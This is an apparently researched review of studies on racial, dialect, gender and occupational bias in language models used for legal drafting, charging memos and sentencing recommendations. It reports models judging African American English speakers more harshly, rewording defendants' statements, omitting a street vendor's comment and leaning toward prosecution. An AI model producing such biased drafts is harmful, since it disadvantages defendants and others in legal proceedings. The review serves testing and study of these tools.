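Most of a general model's training text comes from outside the courts, so a legal draft can pick up prejudices that have nothing to do with legal records. Some groups also barely appear in that text as writers. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open training collections for African American English, a rule-governed variety of English, and found that it made up as little as 0.007 per cent of documents. Developers use automated filters to remove toxic or low-quality pages, and most of the filters tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than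 African American English.

A model can respond to a defendant's race even if the case file doesn't state it, because a name, a turn of phrase or an address can change which words are likely to come next. If the training text often mentioned a neighbourhood alongside gangs and shootings, a defendant's address there could make similar words more likely in the draft. The address may be relevant, though, if the crime happened nearby. There is experimental evidence of such effects for dialect and names, but for places the mechanism is only plausible.

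The best-known experiments come from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speaker. The researchers mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. In one pair, the tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but may differ in topic as well as dialect, and combined the two sets in their main results.

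Hofmann and colleagues put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when the only cue was dialect. The researchers also checked whether the models were reacting to any dialect or any departure from standard grammar, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the results.

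Two further experiments used imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence about the defendant. For an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction for 68.7 per cent of the African American English texts and 62.1 per cent of the standard ones. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the African American English texts and 22.8 per cent of the standard ones. The conviction results exclude T5, which had no single token for "convicted" or "acquitted", and the "base" version of T5 did not show the same pattern in death sentences.

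The experiments showed that dialect alone could change a model's judgement of a person. However, the models are now obsolete, and they made forced choices from far less information than a court would have, such as a tweet in a murder case. The experiments also did not involve drafting a legal argument, where a long case file might dilute the effect or give it more places to appear.

### What human ratings changed

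After a model's general training, developers use human ratings to make it more helpful and less offensive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked openly to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to find and remove open racism but had no comparable measures against prejudice about dialect.

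The ratings may also add bias. Developers often use them to train a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during later training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples of reward models whose preferences changed when the text was in African American English, and evidence that such text is rare in public rating data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports the average loss of accuracy as 4 per cent. Such scoring errors could teach a language model to avoid the dialect, but this does not establish that they make a sentencing draft harsher.

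Later studies have found that the dialect problem persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 tweet pairs to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. They generally rated the African American English tweets worse, and the gap grew when both versions appeared in one prompt. This could matter if a lawyer asks a tool to compare two co-defendants. Naming the dialect also made the bias worse, which differs from the earlier finding that open references to race produced favourable answers.

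Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about short texts. The dialect experiment presented the same content in standard English and African American English. The models labeled the African American English version professional less often by 77 percentage points, labeled its writer hireable less often by 31 points, and labeled the text angry more often by 15 points. The differences had the same direction for all 19 models on all three questions, though the difference for anger was statistically clear in only nine. The question about professional tone may partly measure how formal a text seems, so the results for anger and hireability are better evidence of prejudice against the writer.

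Names had much smaller effects, which were not always unfavourable. Törnberg found that a Black first name lowered the share of "yes" answers about self-discipline by 6 points on average, but raised it for hireability by 3 points, again in all 19 models. He suggests that developers overcorrected for hiring discrimination by name, which is well known and easy to test for. A tool could therefore pass a test that only changes names and still treat people differently by dialect.

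Other results complicate the picture:

- Haq and Saldías gave two smaller models the same tasks with instructions in different dialects. Instructions in African American English led to fewer refusals and slightly more accurate answers than standard English, but also to more negative content on sensitive subjects. The dialect here belonged to the user, whereas in a sentencing case it would usually belong to the defendant.
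- *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) cites earlier work that found no significant dialect difference when models recommended universities or places to live.
- In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), nearly all the models linked dialect speakers to negative traits, though they also reflected the common view that such speakers are friendly. Bias about dialect is therefore not limited to African American English.

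None of these experiments involved a sentencing memorandum, but they make it reasonable to test drafting tools with defendants' own words as well as their names, because a case file may quote text messages, phone calls and letters to the judge.

### Precedents and office templates

The model next receives the documents that a lawyer or search tool chooses for the case. No published experiment seems to have tested whether retrieved precedents or templates carry group bias into a sentencing draft, but they easily could. In Meixner's sample, health arguments with supporting evidence were about half as long for Black and Hispanic defendants as for White defendants. An office whose past memoranda show a similar pattern might use a tool that searches for memoranda about similar clients. If names, neighbourhoods or quoted speech affect what the tool counts as similar, it may choose an earlier Black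 client's memorandum as the template for a new Black client's draft. The new draft could then copy the short health section, even if the new client's medical records are extensive.

A tester could check this fairly easily by keeping the case file fixed, replacing the retrieved memorandum with a fuller one, and seeing whether the health section grows. A second test could change only the client's name and record which memoranda the search returns. If the memoranda differ, the bias enters before the language model starts writing.

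### Police reports in the case file

The case file can itself contain bias, most obviously in the police report. An officer might describe one man as "agitated" and another as "upset" for the same behaviour, and a model that summarises the report may repeat the word or use a stronger one. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) treats the amount of racial bias in police reports as unknown, and warns that generative summaries can exaggerate the sentiment of the original. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) adds that a summary may emphasise different facts depending on a person's gender. Neither paper measures how often these problems occur.

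Software now writes some of these reports. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that its developers were piloting with 326 police agencies. Other products turn body-camera recordings into a draft that the officer checks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, audio transcription is less reliable for people who speak with an accent or in African American English. A defendant's statement could therefore already be wrong in the file when a lawyer first opens it.

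The same memo describes 2025 tests at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers produced reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material errors. In one assault case, the input recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but the report stated that the victim had refused to go. The researchers also gave experienced officers reports with planted errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a research exercise, so they might do better at work.

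These tests measured accuracy and did not compare racial groups. *Hiding in Plain Sight* mentions that an internal audit of Draft One, a report-writing tool from the police technology company Axon, found no racial bias. Axon has an interest in that result, so an independent test would be more convincing.

A false mention of a knife in the report would matter a great deal at sentencing, because it makes the offence look more dangerous. A paired test of the drafting tool would also miss it. A tester who changes only the defendant's name will get the knife in both drafts, and may conclude that the tool is fair. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the report with the recording.

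### The defendant's words in the finished draft

Bias can also enter while the model is writing, particularly when it rephrases what a defendant said. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested preferred standard English continuations, even after text in African American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

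Lawyers normally write memoranda in standard English, so much of this rewording is harmless, but it can change the meaning. In African American English, "I been quit", with stress on "been", means that the speaker quit a long time ago. A draft that turns this into "I have quit" omits how long the defendant has been in recovery, which may be one of the best reasons for a lighter sentence. A lawyer who reads only the draft would have no reason to notice the change, so any passage that paraphrases the defendant needs checking against the original statement. If the lawyer files the draft unchanged and the office saves it as an example, the weaker wording can end up in the next client's memorandum.

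## What experiments on AI-drafted legal arguments found

Very few researchers have had a language model write the same legal argument many times while changing only the identity of someone in the case. The two experiments closest to sentencing both deal with the period before conviction, so neither produced a sentencing memorandum. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo had a model write memos about whether to prosecute people arrested for theft and drug offences. In *The biased co-counsel*, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) asked a newer model to plan the defence of a client accused of rape.

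### Race in 140,000 charging memos

Pulvino and his co-authors expected to find racial bias. They obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City through public records requests and picked 20 at random, all describing arrests for shoplifting, petty theft or drug offences. In each report they replaced the suspect's name with one strongly associated with Black or White men, using 15 names of each kind and leaving all other names unchanged. They also stated the suspect's race and gender, as real police reports do, so the model did not have to infer race from the name. Leaving out these details made no noticeable difference.

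The researchers then wrote a second version of each report and gave it a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate problems with the evidence that might create reasonable doubt. The other eight were severe enough to undermine the whole case, for example because the police had the wrong person.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, at the time a widely used OpenAI model, received each report with four different prompts, in which the user was either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and the instructions were either short or detailed. Short prompts usually produced one to three sentences. Detailed prompts asked for an analysis of the law and facts, then either a reasoned recommendation (for the prosecutor) or a forecast of the prosecutor's next move (for the defence). The model answered each combination of report and prompt 30 times, producing over 140,000 memos.

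Every memo came with a score. Under the detailed prosecutor prompt, a score below 50 favoured dropping the case or sending the suspect to a diversion programme, such as treatment in place of prosecution, and a score above 50 favoured charges. The researchers averaged the 30 scores for each combination and fitted a regression, which in its simplest form is:

score = a + b₁ × White + b₂ × prosecutor + b₃ × short prompt + report effect + error

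"White", "prosecutor" and "short prompt" each equal 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise. The report effect accounts for anything specific to one police report, so b₁ measures the difference between Black and White versions of the same case.

The estimate of b₁ was 0.45 points on a 100-point scale, with slightly harsher scores for White suspects. Its standard error gives a plausible range from about 0.3 points in favour of White suspects to 1.2 points against them. In two versions of the regression that were more elaborate, the gap was 0.31 and 0.45 points, and neither was significant at the 5 per cent level.

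The weight of this null result depends on how small a difference the study could detect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 0.229 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores after removing differences between police reports. Under the researchers' assumptions, σ is between about 4 and 11 points, which makes that difference between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large racial penalty in these scores, but not a gap of half a point, which would rarely change a recommendation.

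The memos were based on only 20 cases, all low-level, so the evidence is narrower than the number of memos makes it look. Stereotypes about dangerousness may matter more when the charge is robbery or assault. These race estimates also cover only the memos' scores, so they don't capture differences in wording. For example, two memos can both score 75 while only one calls the suspect a threat to the neighbourhood.

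Pulvino and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the lack of a racial gap. OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid one, or the model may have favoured prosecution so strongly that race had no room to change the result. Their data allow a rough check of the second explanation. Scores were much lower in cases with severe flaws, which should have left more room for race to matter. The estimated gap in those cases was only 0.65 points larger (standard error about 1 point), again with White suspects scoring higher. This gives the second explanation little support, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

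### The prosecution default

The researchers did find a default toward prosecution. The unaltered reports scored well above 70 on average. A report about a high school student with a marijuana vape averaged 68.5, and one about $13 of goods from a large shop averaged 70.9. Many American prosecutors' offices now drop such cases or send them to diversion.

The table below combines the coefficients from the study's fullest regression. The second column compares scores for unaltered reports with those under the detailed defence prompt. The other columns give the change when the same prompt came with a flawed report.

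| Prompt | Unaltered report, compared with detailed defence prompt | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, defence | 0 | −4.0 | −5.8 | −35.2 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | +6.6 | −4.1 | −6.1 | −31.7 |
| Short, defence | +10.7 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −15.0 |
| Short, prosecutor | +14.0 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −27.7 |

Changing the user from defence lawyer to prosecutor raised the score by 6.6 points with detailed instructions and by about 3 points with short ones. Neither change moved the average recommendation across the midpoint. Only severe flaws made a large difference, and the short defence prompt reduced their effect by more than half.

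A prosecutor could reasonably ignore a minor inconsistency, so the small numbers in that column are not much of a criticism. The moderate flaws are more worrying because they could have given a jury reasonable doubt, yet they lowered the score by at most 6 points. But the researchers created only four such flaws.

Some individual memos are clearly bad. In one case, the police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs, but the model recommended prosecution and cited the "seriousness of the offense". In another case, a defence memo noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted charges. Among memos that mentioned a legal problem, the average score fell to about 45, but 36 per cent still recommended prosecution.

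Three features of the design make the default harder to interpret:

- The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. A defence lawyer who predicts charges is not arguing for them, and may well be right. The researchers chose this wording so that they could compare the two roles, but it means the study never tested whether the model would argue properly for a defendant.
- The short prompts asked for a score out of 10, and the detailed ones for a score out of 100 with a defined midpoint. Some of the 11-point difference between them may come from the scale.
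- No prosecutors scored the same 20 reports. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether 70 is too high for an arrest in which the police found drugs.

The last problem doesn't apply to the severely flawed cases, because a competent lawyer would know something was wrong with them. They are the best evidence that the model favored prosecution too much.

Pulvino and his co-authors also searched the memos for words linked to four themes: public safety, rehabilitation, culpability and legal problems. With detailed prompts, over 40 per cent of the prosecutor memos and about 20 per cent of the defence memos mentioned public safety, although the reports contained no criminal histories. Defence memos mentioned rehabilitation more often. The user's role therefore affected the text, even where it barely changed the score.

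Some themes were also related to the scores. Holding the other factors constant, a set of memos that all used rehabilitation words would score about 16 points lower than a set that never did, and the difference for words about legal problems was 28 points. Public safety and culpability had no clear relationship with the score, perhaps because nearly all the scores were high. The word lists were crude, though. They counted "diversion" as a rehabilitation word, and the detailed prompts used it, so a memo that considered diversion and rejected it would count as mentioning rehabilitation.

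A model's default in charging memos may not carry over to sentencing, because by then a court has convicted the defendant and the lawyer tells the model which side to argue. If it does carry over, the most likely sign would be a defence draft that includes prosecution points the lawyer didn't ask for, such as calling the client a risk to the public without support in the case file. Such a default can apply equally to every defendant and still harm some groups more than others.

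### Would a newer model give the same result?

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already several generations old when *Hiding in Plain Sight* appeared in January 2026. The experiment shows that a widely used model could lean towards prosecution without treating Black and White suspects differently, but lawyers can't use it to predict what a current model will do. Newer models reason much better about law and would probably catch more of the inserted flaws.

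Pulvino and his co-authors argue that better models might also bring back racial bias. They compare GPT-3.5 to a low-resolution camera that captured the outline of a criminal case but missed details such as a name that suggests race. A more capable model might respond more to the facts, which would weaken the prosecution default, but it might also respond more to subtle signs of identity.

The argument doesn't fit their experiment very well, because the reports stated each suspect's race outright and the model did not need fine resolution to detect it. It makes more sense for indirect cues such as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues provide some support there. They found that larger models tended to have stronger hidden stereotypes about speakers of African American English but weaker open stereotypes about African Americans. Their comparison only covers models up to GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence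 about the latest ones.

A more recent medical study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5 on descriptions of 500 emergency patients, each presented with 32 different social or demographic labels and once with no label. The model answered the same four questions about each patient, including how urgently they needed care. Its answers varied with the labels at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and on several measures they seemed to vary more. Treating a patient is a different task from arguing about a defendant, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model is free of the problem.

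Nobody appears to have published a replication of the charging experiment with a newer model. A replication would take fairly little work, since it needs only 20 short reports and four prompts. It would be more useful to have the model argue for the client in the defence prompts instead of making a prediction.

### Motives for a false accusation

Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos did ask for advocacy, and they found much larger differences. Their prompt told GPT-5 to act as an experienced Greek defence lawyer known for "aggressive but legally grounded defense strategies". The client denied a charge of rape. He and the accuser knew each other and had been drinking at a social gathering, there was no immediate medical evidence of force, and the accuser went to the authorities 48 hours later. The researchers varied only whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman. They ran each version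 30 times through the ChatGPT website, in a new anonymous session each time.

This design tests for prejudice against the accuser, not the defendant. Among other tasks, the researchers asked for ten hypotheses about why a false or exaggerated allegation might arise. The table shows in how many of 30 runs they found each motive.

| Suggested motive | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
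| Pressure from a partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Sabotage of a career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Money or a civil claim | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Activism or social justice | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Validation of identity, or coping | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |

Some explanations, such as alcohol and faulty memory, later regret, and fear for one's reputation, were common for all accusers. The legal arguments were also broadly similar. Most differences appeared when the model had to add details to the story. When the prompt asked for facts that might affect a judge's view, 29 of 30 responses about a woman suggested looking at whether she had carried on as normal, compared with 12 about a man and 14 about a transgender woman. Changes in the accuser's wording over time came up in 26 responses about a transgender woman, but in only 5 about a woman and 9 about a man. When the prompt asked what else would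 be useful to know, 80 per cent of responses about a transgender woman mentioned medical or psychological history, which rarely came up for the others.

The prompt required GPT-5 to give ten reasons for a false allegation, so these counts don't measure how often it would suggest that an accuser was lying if nobody asked. A motive counted if it appeared anywhere in a response, so the 28 runs that mentioned family pressure on a woman didn't necessarily present it as the main explanation. Asking for ten motives may also have widened the differences, because once a response has listed alcohol, regret and reputation, the accuser's identity is one of the few details left to build on. A request for three might have produced more similar lists.

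But as Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos point out, the request was the same in all 90 runs, so it cannot by itself explain why the motives changed with the accuser. The facts gave no reason for the change either. In every version, the two people knew each other socially or professionally, which supported a career motive as much for a woman as for a man, and no version mentioned activism.

The choice of keywords is a more serious weakness. The researchers read the outputs, noted recurring terms, and then counted those terms in the same outputs. This tends to exaggerate differences, because some patterns a reader notices are accidents of the sample. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The activism motive appeared in 20 of the 90 runs, and 19 of those were about a transgender woman. If the accuser's identity made no difference, the probability of so uneven a split would be less than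 one in a billion. Even a search through thousands of possible keywords would be very unlikely to find such a split by chance.

The researchers' judgement could also have affected the counts. They sorted the outputs separately for each kind of accuser, so they knew whom each response was about. They agreed well (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78), but they may have shared the same expectations. Identity terms are harder to interpret than the counts for career sabotage and money, because a response about a transgender woman is more likely to mention her identity for any reason, including to warn the lawyer against attacking it. A better test would build the word list from one batch of outputs and apply it to a new batch with the accuser's identity hidden.

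The researchers acknowledge another problem with comparing "woman" and "transgender woman". Mentioning that someone is transgender suggests that this matters to the case, while "woman" alone suggests nothing similar. They propose adding a version that says "cis woman" (a woman who is not transgender). If that version also produced talk of identity and activism, the explicit label would be part of the cause.

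Some of the study's broader criticisms of GPT-5 go further than the evidence. The researchers fault the model for relying on the delay and the lack of injuries, but the prompt told it to use both. They also write that it completely ignored expert evidence about alcohol, but nearly all the responses included a request for the missing objective toxicology. The differences found between accusers don't depend on either criticism.

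A sentencing memorandum has to explain why people acted as they did, although it has little use for theories about a false accusation because the court has already settled guilt. A model that gives men financial motives and women family motives in a rape defence might do something similar when it explains why a defendant committed fraud, but this is a guess that has yet to be tested.

### Occupation in summaries of public comments

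Most paired tests change race or gender, but a study from outside criminal law suggests that this may miss other differences. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) examined how models summarise public comments on proposed US regulations. They took 182 comments on environmental rules, removed clues about the writers, and added a sentence giving a name and an occupation. The 16 names suggested White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and each was paired with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, then summarised every version.

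Occupation was the only cue with a consistent effect. Summaries of the street vendor's comments were about 1 per cent less similar in meaning to the original, and their language was 0.7 of a US school grade simpler. Both differences persisted with other instructions and for comments to both agencies in the study. The loss of similarity appeared in all eight models, ranging from roughly 0.9 per cent for Google's to 1.3 per cent for Anthropic's. The vendor's summaries were also slightly shorter and more positive in tone, but those effects depended on the wording of the prompt.

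These average differences are small, and some of the gap may come from the job titles themselves. The reading-level formula counts syllables, and "street vendor" has three fewer than "financial analyst". If a 50-word summary repeats the writer's occupation once, the shorter title alone lowers the score by about 0.7 of a grade. Repeating "street vendor" could also make a summary look less similar to a comment about air pollution. Testers should remove the identity cue from the output before scoring it.

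But a repeated job title can't explain the worst cases. One model summarised a comment in detail when no name or occupation was attached, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the model wrote that "no further substantive feedback was provided". A lawyer who used a model to condense a client's letters of support could lose a useful one this way. Kim and colleagues also found signs that the gap was wider for poorly argued comments, which they treat as a lead for further work. Spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference.

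Gender had no detectable effect, and the effect of race varied by name. Among the Black names, Darnell Washington changed the summaries more than average and Tamika Jefferson changed them less. Among the Asian names, Hung Nguyen had about an average effect, and the other three had larger ones. A study with only one name per group could have reached a different conclusion about race depending on which names it used. Each combination of race and gender had only two names, so a broader effect of race could still exist.

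Race and gender may have mattered so little here because summarising someone's own words leaves less room for invention than arguing on their behalf. Lawyers still have to summarise interviews, medical records and letters when drafting a sentencing memorandum. Those documents will often mention a client's occupation for good reason, but a low-status job is no reason for a model to leave out part of what the client said.

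### The missing test of sentencing memoranda

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes the defendant's identity and compares complete sentencing memoranda from a current model. The gap matters because companies already sell tools to help write these memoranda. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Callidus advertises AI help with sentencing memoranda and describes its product as "Turbocharged ChatGPT for Criminal Law".

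Several closely related studies had models decide cases rather than argue them. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and varied the defendant's race and social status in sexual assault cases. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors and collected 432,000 decisions about defendants of different backgrounds. Wu found that an emotional statement from the defendant could backfire, a risk to consider when a tool drafts a plea for mercy. Other research, such as *LLMs on Trial* (2025), examined the prison terms that models recommend.

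Other studies cover more everyday legal work, but not criminal advocacy. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) changes details such as gender, nationality or region in Korean court materials and checks whether a model still judges the same statements to be true. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) looks at the answers people get when they ask a model about shared parenting under Czech law.

Researchers may have avoided full memoranda because they are harder to compare than verdicts or sentence lengths, which take seconds to score. Two eight-page arguments can differ in hundreds of ways that only a lawyer would notice. Realistic case files are also hard to get because US federal courts keep presentence reports confidential.

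Together, the existing results don't support a reliable prediction. Race barely affected the scores for an old model's charging memos, while the accuser's identity strongly affected the motives that GPT-5 suggested. The experiments differed in the model, the country, the crime, the task and the person whose identity changed, so any of these could explain the contrast. One plausible explanation is that identity matters more when a model has to come up with reasons than when it works from facts it is given.

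Research on reference letters fits that explanation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which found clear gaps in how models described men's and women's professionalism, excellence and agency. A reference letter resembles the personal part of a defence memorandum, since both try to persuade a reader to think well of someone. If sentencing drafts show the same pattern, the differences should be largest when the case file contains little information but the lawyer still asks for several pages.

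## What experiments on AI sentence recommendations found

Researchers can compare thousands of recommended sentences without asking a lawyer to read any, but the recommendations may not reliably predict how the same model would argue. The model usually plays a judge or juror in these experiments, but when it drafts a memorandum, a lawyer has already told it which side to take and often what sentence to request.

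No published study appears to have compared a model's recommended sentences with its sentencing arguments for the same defendants. Until one does, the findings below are best used to choose which traits to test in drafts.

### How JudiFair works

In the largest of these experiments, *LLMs on Trial*, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere built a set of test cases called JudiFair. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 factors that should not normally affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The factors have 161 possible values in total, and writing each value into each judgment gives 177,100 versions.

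Of the 65 factors, 25 concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, and 40 concern the procedure and the people who run it. For wealth, the inserted sentence states that the defendant has either no savings or a million yuan. The researchers left out cases where Chinese law makes a factor relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

The researchers instructed each model to act as a judge and return only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. They prohibited explanations, so the outputs contain no reasoning to compare with a lawyer's argument. They tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or mid-sized. The main analysis covers 15 of them, with the temperature set to 0 to reduce random variation.

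Their simplest measure, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when one factor changes. It takes no account of direction. For bias, meaning a systematic push one way, they fitted a regression for each factor:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = case effect + α × factor value + error

The case effect accounts for everything specific to one judgment, and α is roughly the proportional difference in sentence length, so a value of 0.05 means a sentence about 5 per cent longer.

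They also checked whether a model's recommendations were further from the real sentence for some groups than for others. Suppose a court gave a man and a woman 60 months each, and a model recommends 50 for the man and 70 for the woman. The model is biased against the woman, but its error is 10 months for both. If it instead recommends 60 for the man and 70 for the woman, it is still biased against her, and its error is also larger for her.

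### Bias in 14 of 15 models

Changing a factor changed the sentence in about 21 per cent of judgments, averaged across the models. The paper's text gives figures of 15 and 18 per cent, but its per-model results average 21 per cent. Two erratic models, at 55 and 59 per cent, raise the average, and the other 13 average 15 per cent. Some of these changes probably reflect random variation between repeated answers, which the measure does not subtract.

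To test for bias, the researchers made 96 comparisons per model and counted how many were significant at the 10 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about ten. The 15 models had between 12 and 39, and the count was too high to attribute to chance for every model except LFM 40B, which had 12. Errors were unequal across groups in 13 or 14 models, depending on the threshold.

That calculation wrongly treats the 96 results as independent. They all come from the same judgments, and the researchers compared every value of a factor with the same reference value. For example, they compared a Muslim, a Buddhist and a Christian judge with the same atheist judge. If a model happens to be lenient in the atheist version, all three comparisons shift together. Mistral Small 3 gave longer sentences with each of the three religious judges than with the atheist one. The calculation counts this as three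 findings, but it may be closer to one.

Such links make a high count more likely by chance. If the results were independent, the count would typically vary by about three around its average of ten. If the links doubled that variation, the 19 significant results for Mistral Small 3 would no longer be very surprising, but the 39 for Phi 4 still would be. There is therefore good evidence of bias in most of these models, though the figure of "14 of 15" is less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. Links between results weaken a further test that pools all the models even more, because every model read the same files.

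Most of the significant effects were below 10 per cent. On a five-year sentence, 5 per cent is three months.

### Which traits changed the sentence

The researchers write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. The best support for this is that at least ten models gave sentences roughly 2 to 10 per cent longer when the file placed the same crime in a high court instead of a primary court. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model could have learned to associate them with long sentences.

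At least seven models also gave longer sentences when the court had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial. A drafting tool might likewise treat detention as a sign of a serious crime. In Meixner's American sample, courts had detained Black defendants more often than White ones, so such a tool would harm Black defendants more even if it ignored race.

The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on gender. The text describes models as generally more lenient to women, but in the tables at least six models gave women sentences 4 to 11 per cent longer than men's, and only two or three gave them shorter ones. The same six models gave ethnic minority defendants sentences 6 to 13 per cent shorter than those of Han Chinese defendants. Someone may have reversed the coding of both factors for those six models, and correcting that would bring their gender results into line with the text. The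 researchers have released their data and code, so others could check this. Until someone does, JudiFair is not good evidence that models favour or disfavour women.

The text also overstates the result for household registration, the Chinese system that ties people to a home area. It describes a consistent penalty for non-local defendants, in line with earlier research on rural migrants, but the tables show small penalties in two models and small advantages in two others.

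The models generally recommended shorter sentences for poor defendants than for rich ones. At least seven models gave a defendant with no savings a sentence 5 to 12 per cent shorter than they gave a defendant with a million yuan, while one small model, LFM 7B, gave the poorer defendant a sentence 8 per cent longer.

Some effects can't have come from court records. Chinese judgments do not normally mention sexual orientation, yet at least four models recommended sentences 1 to 5 per cent longer for gay or bisexual defendants. Several models also changed their recommendations according to the judge's savings. LFM 7B recommended sentences 40 per cent shorter when the judge was penniless, a difference with no legal justification. These effects could come from general internet text, or from models reacting to an unusual statement in a legal document.

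Trivial details can also produce differences as large as some of the identity effects. Qwen2.5 72B gave sentences about 2 per cent longer for crimes committed in summer than in spring. A 2 per cent gap between two groups of defendants would be unfair if real, but it is weak evidence of prejudice about either group in particular.

### Are more accurate models more biased?

Among the 15 models, those whose recommendations were closer to the real sentences tended to have more significant biases (p = 0.004). The researchers suggest that a model that learns patterns from real judgments also learns their inequities. If so, making a model better at legal prediction would not necessarily make it fairer.

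The correlation between the size of a model's errors and its number of biases is −0.70 across all 15 models, but it depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biases. Without LFM 40B, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 14.

A simpler explanation is noise. The analysis counts statistically detectable biases but ignores their size. An erratic model's scattered answers hide any consistent bias, so the model will appear both inaccurate and unbiased. Raising the temperature to 1 had the same effect. Phi 4's count of significant biases fell from 39 to 12, while its inconsistency rose from 17 to 77 per cent. Defendants were no better off, because their recommended sentences depended more on chance.

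The researchers found no clear relationship between bias and a model's release date or country of origin. But the release dates of the models they tested span only about a year, and all the models are now old. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) praises JudiFair's size and method but notes that it covers only Chinese law.

### Which groups the models disfavoured

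Findings differ across studies on which groups models treat more harshly. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. The models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, the opposite of the main pattern in JudiFair. The gap was mostly in scenarios where sexual orientation had some bearing on the context, whereas JudiFair added it as a bare fact to unrelated cases. Including general legal principles in the prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it.

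The models in that study gave reasons, none of which mentioned sexual orientation. A lawyer who read them would have found nothing to object to. This suggests that checking one draft for offensive language is not enough to test a drafting tool. The tester also needs to compare it with the draft for a comparable defendant.

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment with three models and found a similarly surprising effect of race. The models judged White defendants in sexual assault cases more harshly than Black defendants. The human participants in the original study had done the same, so it is hard to attribute the result only to developers' efforts to avoid racism against Black people. When Sun and colleagues asked the models about possible reasons, the answers linked part of the effect to stereotypes about which race commits which crime, and part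 to a tendency to punish members of one's own group for disgracing it. A model has no racial group, so the second explanation may only reflect how people write about such cases.

In the same experiment, the models seemed harsher than the human jurors when they rated guilt but more lenient when they gave a verdict. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the probability of guilt at 64 on average, compared with 59 for the jurors. Yet they chose a guilty verdict 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the jurors. If ratings and verdicts can diverge this far, sentence lengths and written arguments could too.

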